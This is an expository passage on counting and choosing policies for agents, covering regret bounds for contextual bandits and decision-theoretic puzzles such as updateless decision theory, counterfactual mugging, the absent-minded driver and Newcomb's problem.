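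A deterministic policy's own actions rule out 14 of the 21 histories, leaving one for each of the seven percept sequences. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to fill in the 14 unreachable entries without changing the behaviour, so the 2,097,152 policies produce only 128 distinct behaviours. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore define deterministic policies on percept histories alone.

The smaller number also follows from a recursion. Choose the first action, then choose a policy for the remaining steps after each percept that may come next:

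N(1) = |A|, N(h) = |A| · N(h − 1)^|P|

With two actions and two percepts, N(2) = 2 × 2² = 8 and N(3) = 2 × 8² = 128.

If the permitted actions vary with the history, the first factor becomes a sum, because different actions can leave different numbers of ways to continue. Let K(η) be the set of actions permitted after history η, and N(η) the number of ways to act from η onwards. At the last step N(η) = |K(η)|. Before that,

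N(η) = Σ ∏ N(ηap), with the sum over a in K(η) and the product over p in P

Suppose a new warehouse rule makes the robot wait for one step after it charges, whatever it perceives. Starting from "clear" with two steps to go, the robot has six possible continuations if it goes, six if it waits, and one if it charges, so there are 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 policies. If each policy also had to fill in the table rows for actions the robot did not take, there would be 3 × 6 × 6 × 1 = 108.

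*Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes software for analysing games, illustrates the distinction between full and reduced strategies with a larger example than Osborne and Rubinstein's. Player 2 faces four separate choices between two moves, and so has 2⁴ = 16 full strategies. The choice between g and h comes up only if player 2 has earlier picked b over a, so a reduced strategy that picks a leaves it out. Each reduced strategy therefore combines a, bg or bh with either c or d and either e or f, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

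The software avoids listing even the reduced strategies by using the sequence form. This form assigns a weight to each sequence of a player's own moves and requires the weights to satisfy one equation for each situation in which the player must choose. The number of weights grows with the size of the game tree, while the number of reduced strategies typically grows exponentially with it. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) notes that the reduced strategies correspond one to one to the solutions in which every weight is 0 or 1, so the sequence form leaves none of them out.

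### Policies that involve chance

As soon as two actions are open at some percept, there are infinitely many stochastic policies, since the probability of an action can take any value between 0 and 1. Their dimension, the number of probabilities one can set independently, replaces the count. At percept p it is |K(p)| − 1, because the probabilities must sum to 1. For memoryless stochastic policies that comply with K, the total is

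d = Σ (|K(p)| − 1), over all p in P

The robot's map gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Without the map, the dimension would be 6.

These policies form a triangular prism, because the distributions over three actions form a triangle, those over two form a line segment, and a single permitted action is a point. The prism's six corners are the six deterministic compliant policies. Each prohibition lowers the dimension by exactly one as long as an action remains, whereas the number of bits it removes depends on how many actions were left. Limits on probabilities can leave the dimension unchanged. For example, a rule that the robot may charge at "clear" at most 10% of the time cuts off part of the prism, but what remains is still three-dimensional.

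Drawing one of the six deterministic policies at random before the shift takes five independent probabilities instead of three. The extra two describe correlations between rows, such as when a single coin toss decides both whether the robot goes at "clear" and whether it charges at "battery low". A memoryless policy that makes a new random choice at every step cannot reproduce these correlations.

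A history-based policy that randomises independently at each step can reproduce the behaviour of any lottery over deterministic policies, by the equivalence described earlier. Game theorists call this equivalence Kuhn's theorem, and *Game Theory Explorer* derives it from the sequence form. In the example with two actions, two percepts and three steps, a lottery over the 128 deterministic policies needs 127 probabilities, while independent choices after each of the 21 histories need only 21.

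### Searching through all of them

A finite team problem of the kind that Oliehoek and colleagues study always has a best combination of policies that uses no randomness, so in principle a computer could find one by evaluating every combination of such policies. In one of their test problems, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can listen or open either door, and hears the tiger on the left or right, sometimes wrongly. With three actions and two percepts each, the pair has 3¹⁴ combinations of policies over three steps, which is fewer than five million. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ over four steps and about 4 × 10²⁹ over five. A computer that evaluated a billion combinations per second would need a little over two days for four steps and about 12 trillion years for five.

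One remedy is to work backwards from the last step and keep only a few good trees at each stage. The amount of computation then grows only linearly with the horizon, but still exponentially with the number of percepts. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) gives an example with two agents, each with two actions and five percepts, where the method keeps five trees per agent. Each agent can build 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 new trees from these, which is the recursion above with 5 in place of N(h − 1), so there are 6,250² = 39,062,500 pairs to evaluate.

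Forbidding each agent one of its two first actions would cut this number to a quarter. Ignoring two of the five percepts would cut it to 62,500, because the number of percepts is in the exponent and the number of actions is in the base. The paper's own improvement also reduces the number of percepts, by leaving out those that are unlikely to come next. For example, robots that have just turned away from a building's entrance are unlikely to see the same door a moment later.

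Simple constraints on the policy also help the search in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013), because they reduce both the number of candidates and the work per candidate. The search looks for the best policy with a limited memory by filling in the policy piece by piece and abandoning partial policies that cannot lead to the best one. In the worst case the work is exponential in the number of free choices, but in simulations the search examined far fewer partial policies than in the worst case.

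A problem with many possible policies is not necessarily hard. An agent that can observe the full state of a Markov decision process with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ memoryless policies, yet standard methods find a best one efficiently. They compute how good each state is from the states that can follow it, instead of comparing whole policies.

### Most policies have no short program

An agent with two actions and a 20-bit percept has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible percepts and therefore 2^1,048,576 memoryless deterministic policies, a number with 315,653 digits. A program is a string of bits, and fewer than 2^L strings are shorter than L bits, so programs of under a million bits can implement at most one in 2^48,576 of these policies. For nearly all the rest, no program is much shorter than the policy's table of actions, which takes up 128 kilobytes. This holds for any programming language,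 because the argument depends only on the number of strings.

Russell and Subramanian make a related calculation for a chess computer with eight megabytes of program memory. The memory holds 2²⁶ bits, so there are 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, though far fewer play legal chess. The number of possible programs equals the number of policies for 26-bit percepts and two actions. With one more bit per percept, the number of policies is squared, and at most one policy in 2^(2²⁶) has a program that fits in the memory. Two pixels of an ordinary colour image already take 48 bits. Russell and Subramanian emphasise the problem of deadlines, but this shortage of programs would remain even if the computer had unlimited time.

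A permitted-action map can shorten these descriptions. If a rule forbids one of the two actions whenever the leading bit of the percept is 1, it settles half the rows, and the rule plus 524,288 bits is enough to specify any compliant policy. This saves nearly half the bits, but a typical policy still needs an enormous table.

The policies people want are seldom typical in this sense. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes an office robot whose policy is a short decision tree that covers every state, however many there are. When the robot has coffee that someone has requested, it hands over the coffee if it is in the office. If it is elsewhere, it goes to the office, but first picks up any waiting mail if it is in the mailroom.

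### What a count means for learning

The logarithm of the number of policies also appears in guarantees about how fast an agent can learn. The simplest setting is the contextual bandit. At each of T steps, the learner receives a percept, picks an action, and observes only that action's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Its actions do not affect later percepts. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single policy in a set of N policies chosen beforehand.

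The Exp4 algorithm assigns equal starting weights to the N policies. When a percept arrives, Exp4 adds up the weights of the policies that pick each action, then draws an action with probability proportional to its total. For every policy that picked the drawn action, the estimated loss is the observed loss divided by the probability of drawing that action. For all other policies, the estimate is zero. Exp4 then shrinks each policy's weight exponentially in its estimated loss.

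The division corrects for actions that Exp4 rarely draws. An action with a true loss of 0.5 and a probability of one quarter gives an estimate of 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. Since one observation updates every policy that agrees with the action, the learner does not have to try the policies one by one. The regret is at most

√(2T · |A| · ln N)

as *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) records. A learner that treated each policy as a separate option, without using the overlaps between them, would have a bound of order √(T · N · ln N), according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012).

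For the set of all memoryless deterministic policies, ln N is |P| · ln |A|. A permitted-action map reduces this to the sum of ln |K(p)| over all percepts p. If the robot's percepts don't depend on its actions, the bound applies, and regret over 10,000 steps is guaranteed to be at most 445 with all 27 policies and at most 328 with the six compliant ones.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* also considers running a separate learner for each percept, which gives the same bound as Exp4 when every policy is in the set. A better way to use the map is to have each of these learners consider only the permitted actions. If the three percepts arrive equally often, the learners' bounds then add up to about 244. "Person ahead" contributes nothing to this total because only one action is permitted, so there is nothing to learn.

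These reductions in regret are relative to the best compliant policy. If the best policy overall breaks the rules, the learner may have less regret but still lose more in total. In the extreme case, if the map permits only waiting, regret is zero but the robot never delivers a bin.

### Is the logarithm unavoidable?

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a simple argument that some dependence on ln N is unavoidable. The argument uses ln N / ln |A| unrelated problems, each with its own best action, and includes a policy for every combination of best actions. These are all the memoryless policies on that many percepts. Learning about one percept doesn't help with another, so the learner has to learn the best action for each one separately, and the regret is at least of order √(T · |A| · ln N / ln |A|).

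That left a gap of a factor of √(ln |A|) below Exp4's guarantee, which Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) closed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. They proved that when N is at least |A|, the best regret any learner can guarantee against every set of N policies is of order √(T · |A| · ln(N / |A|)). An algorithm from 2014 achieves this.

The hard case divides the actions into pairs and gives each pair its own batch of policies, which choose only between those two actions. At each step, one action in every pair is right. Every policy is right with probability ½, except one, which is right with probability ½ + ε. To find that policy's batch, a learner has to test the batches one at a time, and each test takes on the order of ln(N / |A|) / ε² steps. If ε is small enough, the learner uses up its T steps before finding the batch, and its regret is of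 order εT.

With more policies, Exp4 needs more computation as well as more data. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that its running time grows with the number of policies, N, rather than with log N, which makes the algorithm prohibitively slow for large sets of policies.

When actions affect which percepts come next, the logarithm of the number of policies is not enough to determine how much data the learner needs. Different policies may lead to different states, and the learner can infer little about a policy from observations in states it never reaches. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) measures this spread with the spanning capacity of a set of policies, which is roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies can collectively reach in any deterministic environment.

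Two sets of 1,024 policies can differ greatly in how many state-action pairs they reach. One set contains every memoryless policy for ten states and two actions, and its policies can reach at most 20 pairs between them. The other contains every fixed sequence of ten actions, regardless of the percepts. If each sequence leads to a different state, these policies reach 1,024 different pairs at the tenth step alone.

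*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. To find a policy within ε of the best in the set, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs at most on the order of H · C · ln(N / δ) / ε² samples, where H is the horizon, C is the spanning capacity, and N is the number of policies in the set. A permitted-action map can lower both N and C. For the set of fixed sequences, most of the possible reduction in samples comes from lowering C.

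### Similar, unlikely and harmful policies

The number of policies, N, doesn't reflect how often they agree. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for contextual bandits that takes agreement into account. For deterministic policies, its measure of disagreement at a given step is the number of different actions the policies pick, minus one. For the robot's six compliant policies, this is 2 at "clear", 0 at "person ahead" and 1 at "battery low". These numbers add up to the dimension of the prism. If "person ahead" becomes more frequent, the average disagreement falls and the bound improves, even though N is still 6.

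The share of policies that do something is not the probability that an agent will do it, because policies aren't chosen at random. Nine of the warehouse robot's 27 policies are forbidden because they pair "person ahead" with "go". But a designer writes the robot's program or a learning algorithm adjusts it, and either process can strongly favour some policies over others. A learning algorithm might be almost certain to produce one of the nine forbidden policies if its reward is badly chosen, and very unlikely to if the reward is good.

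The number of bits a rule removes does not measure how well it protects people either. Requiring the robot to wait at "person ahead" removes 1.585 bits, but so does requiring it to charge whenever the aisle is clear, which protects nobody and stops all deliveries. In a building where the robot never meets anyone, the waiting rule still removes 1.585 bits but does not change what the robot does. This is why Song and Marrero, who try to keep as many treatments on the list as possible, separately limit how much health a patient could lose through the worst choices from it.

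## Choosing an action and choosing a policy

An agent can wait for a percept and then pick the action that looks best, or it can compare whole policies before any percept arrives and then follow the best one. For the warehouse robot, both methods normally give the same table. They can give different tables if the agent has copies of itself, forgets where it has been, or deals with someone who predicts its behaviour. Decision theorists disagree about which method is rational in those cases.

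### When the two methods agree

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work in the 1950s is still a standard basis for expected utility theory, described a decision as a choice between acts, which are functions from states of the world to consequences. Taking an umbrella, for example, maps "rain" to staying dry and "no rain" to carrying an umbrella needlessly. The agent assigns a probability to each state and a number, its utility, to each consequence, and picks the act with the highest average utility. The probabilities of the states are the same whichever act the agent picks.

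A policy is an act of this kind, with percepts in place of states. Policy f maps each percept p to an action f(p), and p and f(p) together lead to a consequence, so the policy assigns a consequence to every percept. If the consequence also depends on facts that the percept does not reveal, averaging over those facts gives an expected utility u(p, a) for each action a at each percept p.

Suppose exactly one percept arrives and two conditions hold. The "fixed odds" condition is that each percept has the same probability, Pr(p), under every policy. The "separate payoffs" condition is that the expected utility at p depends only on p and the action performed there, and not in any other way on the policy. Then

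EU(f) = Σ Pr(p) · u(p, f(p)), over all p in P

Each term depends on only one row of the policy's table, so changing the row for "clear" doesn't change the other terms. An agent that picks a best action at every percept makes every term as large as possible, so no policy can have a larger sum. A policy with the largest sum must also have a best action at every percept that has positive probability, since otherwise changing the row for that percept could increase the sum. At percepts with probability zero, the choice of action doesn't affect the sum, but an agent that waited for the percept before choosing would still pick a best action.

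For the robot, the probabilities and utilities could be:

| Percept | Probability | go | wait | charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| person ahead | 0.2 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| battery low | 0.1 | −20 | −5 | 2 |

Choosing the best action in each row gives the robot's original policy, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.7. Finding it requires comparing only the actions within each row, not all 27 policies. The same proof works under a permitted-action map, with the best action chosen from K(p) at each percept p, because the map allows every combination of permitted actions.

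The real robot acts many times, and its actions affect which percepts come later, so the odds of each percept are no longer fixed after the first step. This alone does not make choosing an action differ from choosing a policy. An agent that remembers its whole history can work out the best last action after every history, then the best action before that, and so on back to the first. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that an agent with perfect recall has no reason to make a decision at one time rather than another.

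### Two copies with one program

Wei Dai, who devised an approach called updateless decision theory (UDT), found a simple case in which separate payoffs fail. Someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and answers A or B, without communicating with the other. If the answers differ, each copy gets $10. If they match, neither gets anything. There are four mappings from numbers to answers:

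| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

A copy that sees "1" and considers only its own answer has to guess how the other copy's answer relates to its own. If it assumes that the other copy will give the same answer because it runs the same program, A and B are both worth nothing. If it assumes that the other will give the opposite answer, both are worth $10. A and B tie either way, and a tie-breaking rule that ignores the number, such as "take the first letter", makes both copies answer A. Tossing a coin would be better, but the copies would still match half the time, so each would get $5 on average.

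Comparing whole mappings also produces a tie, between the two in the middle of the table, but here the same rule works. Both copies run the same calculation, and if both choose the tied mapping that comes first alphabetically, copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. Listing the good answers for each number separately would not be enough. At each number, one of the best mappings gives A and the other gives B, so the list would also allow the two mappings that earn nothing.

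The two ways of reasoning correspond to two versions of Dai's theory, which McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally. The world consists of one or more programs, some of which may run the agent's algorithm as a part. E is a complete record of how all these programs run, and U(E) is its utility. In the original version, UDT1, the algorithm also has a function M, its "mathematical intuition". M(p, a, E) is the probability that E would be the record if the algorithm were to return action a on percept p. When p arrives, UDT1 computes

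EUₚ(a) = Σ M(p, a, E) · U(E), over all E

for every action and returns the action with the highest value. The theory is updateless because the arrival of p does not rule out any records. The sum still includes worlds in which the algorithm receives a different percept, if its answer to p makes a difference there.

In the revised version, UDT1.1, the designer also specifies a set I of mappings from percepts to actions that the algorithm may, for all it knows, be implementing. M now takes a whole mapping f, and the algorithm computes

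EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), over all E

for every f in I. This calculation does not depend on any percept. The algorithm finds the best mapping f\*, and when p arrives it returns f\*(p). If I contains every mapping, the calculation is practical only when there are few percepts.

I resembles the set of policies that comply with a permitted-action map, but McAllister excludes a mapping from I because the algorithm has information that it is not implementing that mapping, rather than because somebody forbids it. A designer could use I to exclude mappings for either reason. I could also contain only the two mappings in which the copies disagree, a set that no permitted-action map can express.

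Some have argued that UDT1 does not need the revision. M can be any function that gives sensible probabilities, so a designer could make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will answer B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will answer A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from answering A and nothing from answering B, so it answers A. Copy 2 answers B by the same reasoning, and both beliefs come true. The objection is that a designer who can choose the beliefs can make UDT1 return any answer, including the worst.

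A more careful defence restricts the algorithm's beliefs without mentioning which answers win. The algorithm must be certain what would follow from each answer, the result it expects must occur, and it must be right about what would happen if only one copy's answer changed. For the two copies, the only beliefs that meet these requirements lead to different answers. But there are two ways for the answers to differ, and nothing in the problem favours either, so it is hard to see what would justify the algorithm's certainty. A designer who picks one of them has in effect chosen the mapping for the algorithm.

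The defence also fails on a similar problem in *Updateless decision theory*, an introductory article. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent is certain, whichever side it sees, that it would have taken $10 on the other. It takes the $10, because asking for $20 would create a mismatch. Its beliefs meet all the requirements of the defence, since they are certain, true, and right about what a change in one answer would do, yet the agent gets half of what it could have had. UDT1.1 compares the mappings as wholes and takes $20 on both sides.

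### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

In the coin example, the agent loses nothing by considering what it would do on the other side, but Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case where doing so loses it money. Omega, a trustworthy and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, Omega asks for the $100. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails.

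The expected gain from a policy of paying is

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the expected gain from refusing is $0. But after tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. Fixed odds hold here, since no policy affects the coin. Separate payoffs fail because the payoff on heads depends on what the policy would do on tails.

Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's probability of being right is above 50.5%. If that probability is q, paying is worth −$50 + $5,000q and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − q).

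A symmetric version of the problem removes the dependence on luck. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides always gains $9,900, while one that refuses on both sides gains nothing. This version is easier to accept partly because the agent that pays receives money, whereas in Nesov's version the agent that sees tails never does.

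Whether other decision theories recommend paying depends on when the agent has to decide. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by how good the agent could expect things to be if it learned that it had performed the action. If Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a simulation, then, according to *Updateless decision theory*, they give these answers:

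| When the agent can commit itself | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | agrees to pay | agrees to pay |
| After the scan, before it sees the coin | refuses | agrees to pay |
| After it sees tails | refuses | refuses |

The causal agent changes its answer after the scan because its commitment can no longer affect the simulation. The evidential agent keeps treating its choice as evidence about the simulation until it learns that it can no longer receive the heads payment. Even under causal or evidential decision theory, an agent that thinks it might be the simulation can have a reason to pay, since its answer might then earn the original agent the $10,000.

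The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise, paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − r) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × r. Paying is better only if r is below about 33%.

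If the agent may dismiss No-mega because it has met Omega, someone has to explain why it may not also dismiss heads because the coin landed tails, since it learned both facts from the same message. McAllister's formalism settles this by having the designer specify M in advance, which leaves open how much the designer should build into it. A better reason to set No-mega aside is that for every predictor who rewards refusal, one can imagine another who rewards payment, and without evidence for either, they roughly cancel out.

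### A driver who meets the same percept twice

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem involves only a poor memory, with no predictor or copies. The driver sits in a bar and plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other.

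There is one percept, "intersection", so without randomness there are only two policies. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, and no such policy gets the driver home. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the chance of reaching home is p(1 − p) and the chance of reaching the motel is p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If the driver instead draws one of the two deterministic policies at random before leaving the bar, the expected payoff is at most 1, because the driver then does the same thing at both intersections. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at each step can beat every deterministic policy only in problems of this kind, where the agent can meet the same percept twice on one path and cannot tell the occasions apart.

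Now suppose the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Under the plan to continue with probability 2/3, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. So, of all visits to an intersection, a share of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 are to the first. If α is the probability of being at the first intersection, the expected payoff from continuing with probability p from now on is

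α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

and the best choice is p = (7α − 3) / 6α, or zero if this is negative. With α = 0.6, it comes to 1/3. The driver who planned to continue two times out of three now wants to continue one time out of three. Nothing unexpected has happened, since the driver knew at the bar that there would be an intersection, and the driver's preferences are the same.

The reversal is starker if the driver cannot randomise. The best plan is to continue, so a driver at an intersection is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Exiting then gives an average of 2, compared with 1 for continuing. But a driver who would always exit can never reach the second intersection, so he must be at the first, where exiting gives 0. Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the principle of keeping to a plan unless something changes conflicts with that of maximising expected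 payoff at every moment.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one intersection controls only the action there, not the action at the other. The calculation that gave 1/3 changed both at once. Suppose instead that the driver keeps the other intersection at 2/3 and changes only this one. Continuing at the first intersection is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, so the expected payoff is

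0.6 × 2p + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6

whatever p is. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the plan.

This removes the conflict, but the driver still needs the plan. As Wei Dai observes in *The absent minded driver*, a policy can pass this test at every intersection without being the best policy. If the driver cannot randomise, no policy passes. A driver who always continues would do better by exiting now, and a driver who always exits would do better by continuing once and exiting at the next intersection. Dai proposes instead that the driver remember or recompute the best plan at each intersection and carry it out, which does not require the probability of being at the first. If the algorithm receives a random string as well as the percept, UDT1 does this by returning "exit" for a third of the strings.

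In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein surveyed the replies to their example and found that most gave an exit probability of 1/3, as the original plan does, but for different reasons. Some treated the driver as two independent agents, for example, and others assumed that the driver reconsiders only at the first intersection. Another approach assumes that any new choice also applies at later intersections, as in the calculation that gave 1/3 as the chance of continuing. The only policy that such a driver would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

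Piccione and Rubinstein accept that each assumption removes the paradox, but see no reason to regard any of them as the only correct one. They ask why a driver should believe that changing his action at one intersection is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances at the other. The policy approach avoids this question because a single row of the table governs both intersections, so evaluating the row takes both into account.

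### Environments that respond to the policy

Newcomb's problem needs only one percept and one action. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the dilemma as a conflict between the principles of dominance and expected utility. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents that take only the opaque box can expect far more money.

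With only one percept, the payoff can depend only on the policy's entry for that percept, which the predictor learns before the agent acts. Taking one box is best if choosing an action means choosing that entry, with the prediction changing to match, but taking both boxes is best if it means choosing an action while the prediction stays fixed.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that have to learn in such a setting. In its model, the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are and treat it the same every day, so careful driving looks good. If all cars of that type are known to be careful, other drivers may cut them off,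 and some of the benefit disappears.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller payoffs. Let x be the probability with which the policy takes one box, and suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. Taking one box then has an expected reward of 10x, and taking both has an expected reward of 5 + 10x. For any fixed policy, taking both is better by 5. But the expected reward of the policy itself is

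x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

which is greatest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action in each state, increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others, as several standard algorithms do. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner finds that taking both boxes yields 5 more, whatever its current policy. As it shifts towards taking both, the predictor fills the opaque box less often and the learner's reward falls. If its policy settles, it always takes both boxes and receives 5 instead of 10.

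The general theorem is that if such a learner converges to a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows the policy. If some other action were better, the estimates would eventually show it and the learner would move away from the policy. At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but it might not be good, and the learner might not find it.

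Death in Damascus illustrates the second difficulty. The agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it predicts the agent will be. The agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. An agent that always goes to the same city gets 0. One that picks each city with probability 1/2 gets 5 on average, which is the best possible, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. But one standard learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimated reward and explores at random with a small, shrinking probability. It never picks the two cities with equal probability, so it can never converge.

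A learner that randomises more smoothly can do better. In a version of the problem in which Death is less harsh in Aleppo, the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues found in simulations that such a learner reliably reached this policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which the learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to pick each action a third of the time, and whenever the learner gets close to this policy, its estimates move it away again.

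The results concern learners that evaluate actions. Bell and colleagues note that a learner evaluating whole policies usually converges to the best of the policies it considers, and would learn to take one box. A learner that stops trying the second box too early can also keep taking one box, because it never finds out that both would pay more. It then does better because it has missed this fact.

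Bell and colleagues also describe a coordination game that matches the $10 and $20 problem, in which the agent and its opponent use the same policy. They get 2 each if both play a, 1 each if both play b, and nothing if they differ. Always playing b is ratifiable even though always playing a yields twice as much. A learner that evaluates one action at a time can therefore get stuck on the worse option, as can a UDT1 agent with unfortunate beliefs.

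An environment can even respond to parts of the policy that the agent never uses. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each percept includes a reward, and after every action the environment simulates what the agent would have done if all its earlier rewards had been zero. The reward is 1 if the simulated action matches the actual one and −1 if it differs. Once the agent has received a non-zero reward, it will never have the histories used in the simulation, but its reward still depends on the actions its policy assigns to them.

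### Whether the earlier plan still matters

Many philosophers accept these calculations but deny that they show what an agent should do once the percept has arrived. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* argues this against a close relative of UDT. In one of his examples, an agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so agents known to refuse are rarely blackmailed, and the best policy is to refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, because the agent is already being blackmailed and avoiding the blackmail is not one of its options.

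Defenders of the policy approach answer that agents who refuse do better. Schwarz replies that among agents facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, and that agents who refuse do better only if one also counts the situations they avoid. He agrees that this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But even then the result depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for following the policy approach. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

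A further, technical objection is that evaluating an action under the theory Schwarz criticises requires supposing that the agent's decision procedure, a mathematical function, has a different output from its actual one. This is like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the theory needs another account of such suppositions, and Schwarz knows of no good one. UDT has the same gap, since McAllister's M supplies the probabilities but the formalism does not explain how to compute them.

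In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz considers an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that causal agents get into trouble when they choose one step at a time. The agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that one. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

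| Plan | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, an agent that trusts the predictor bets "right", so it ends up with either the first or the third plan. But the fourth plan pays $50 more than the first whatever the prediction was, and the second pays $50 more than the third. The agent knows in advance that a different plan would make it better off.

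Schwarz does not think this counts against causal decision theory. He argues that comparing plans assumes a kind of control that the agent does not have. When the agent chooses boxes, it does not control its later bet, and it should treat that bet like another person's act. Two people who each do the best they can may also end up with a result that is worse for both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

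The example also shows that "choose the best policy" is an incomplete instruction. If the prediction stays fixed while the agent compares plans, the first and third plans are ruled out. If the prediction changes with the plan, as in UDT1.1, and the predictor is nearly always right, the four plans are worth about $125, $75, $25 and −$25. The first plan is then the best, and Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory also arrives at it step by step. So whether to evaluate actions or policies is a separate question from whether a change of policy also changes what others have predicted.

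Another objection is that the policy approach is just a form of commitment. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself to refuse blackmail if it can do so beforehand and the blackmailer will know. An agent could also commit in general to doing, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to. It would then refuse the blackmailer and pay Omega without anyone having to claim that either action is rational at the time. *Updateless decision theory* comes close to this view when it describes a UDT agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make.

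This covers most cases, but not all. Nesov's agent cannot make a specific commitment, because it does not know about the game until the coin has landed. A general commitment helps only if the agent made it earlier, and a causal agent has reason to make one only to influence predictions not yet made. If Omega scanned a causal agent yesterday and the agent makes its general commitment today, it will exclude Omega's game. A UDT agent will pay no matter when Omega scanned it.

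An engineer can also get some of the same behaviour by changing what the agent wants instead of its decision theory. Schwarz points out that a causal agent with a strong enough sense of pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He would build an agent of this kind for a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he believes such situations practically never arise.

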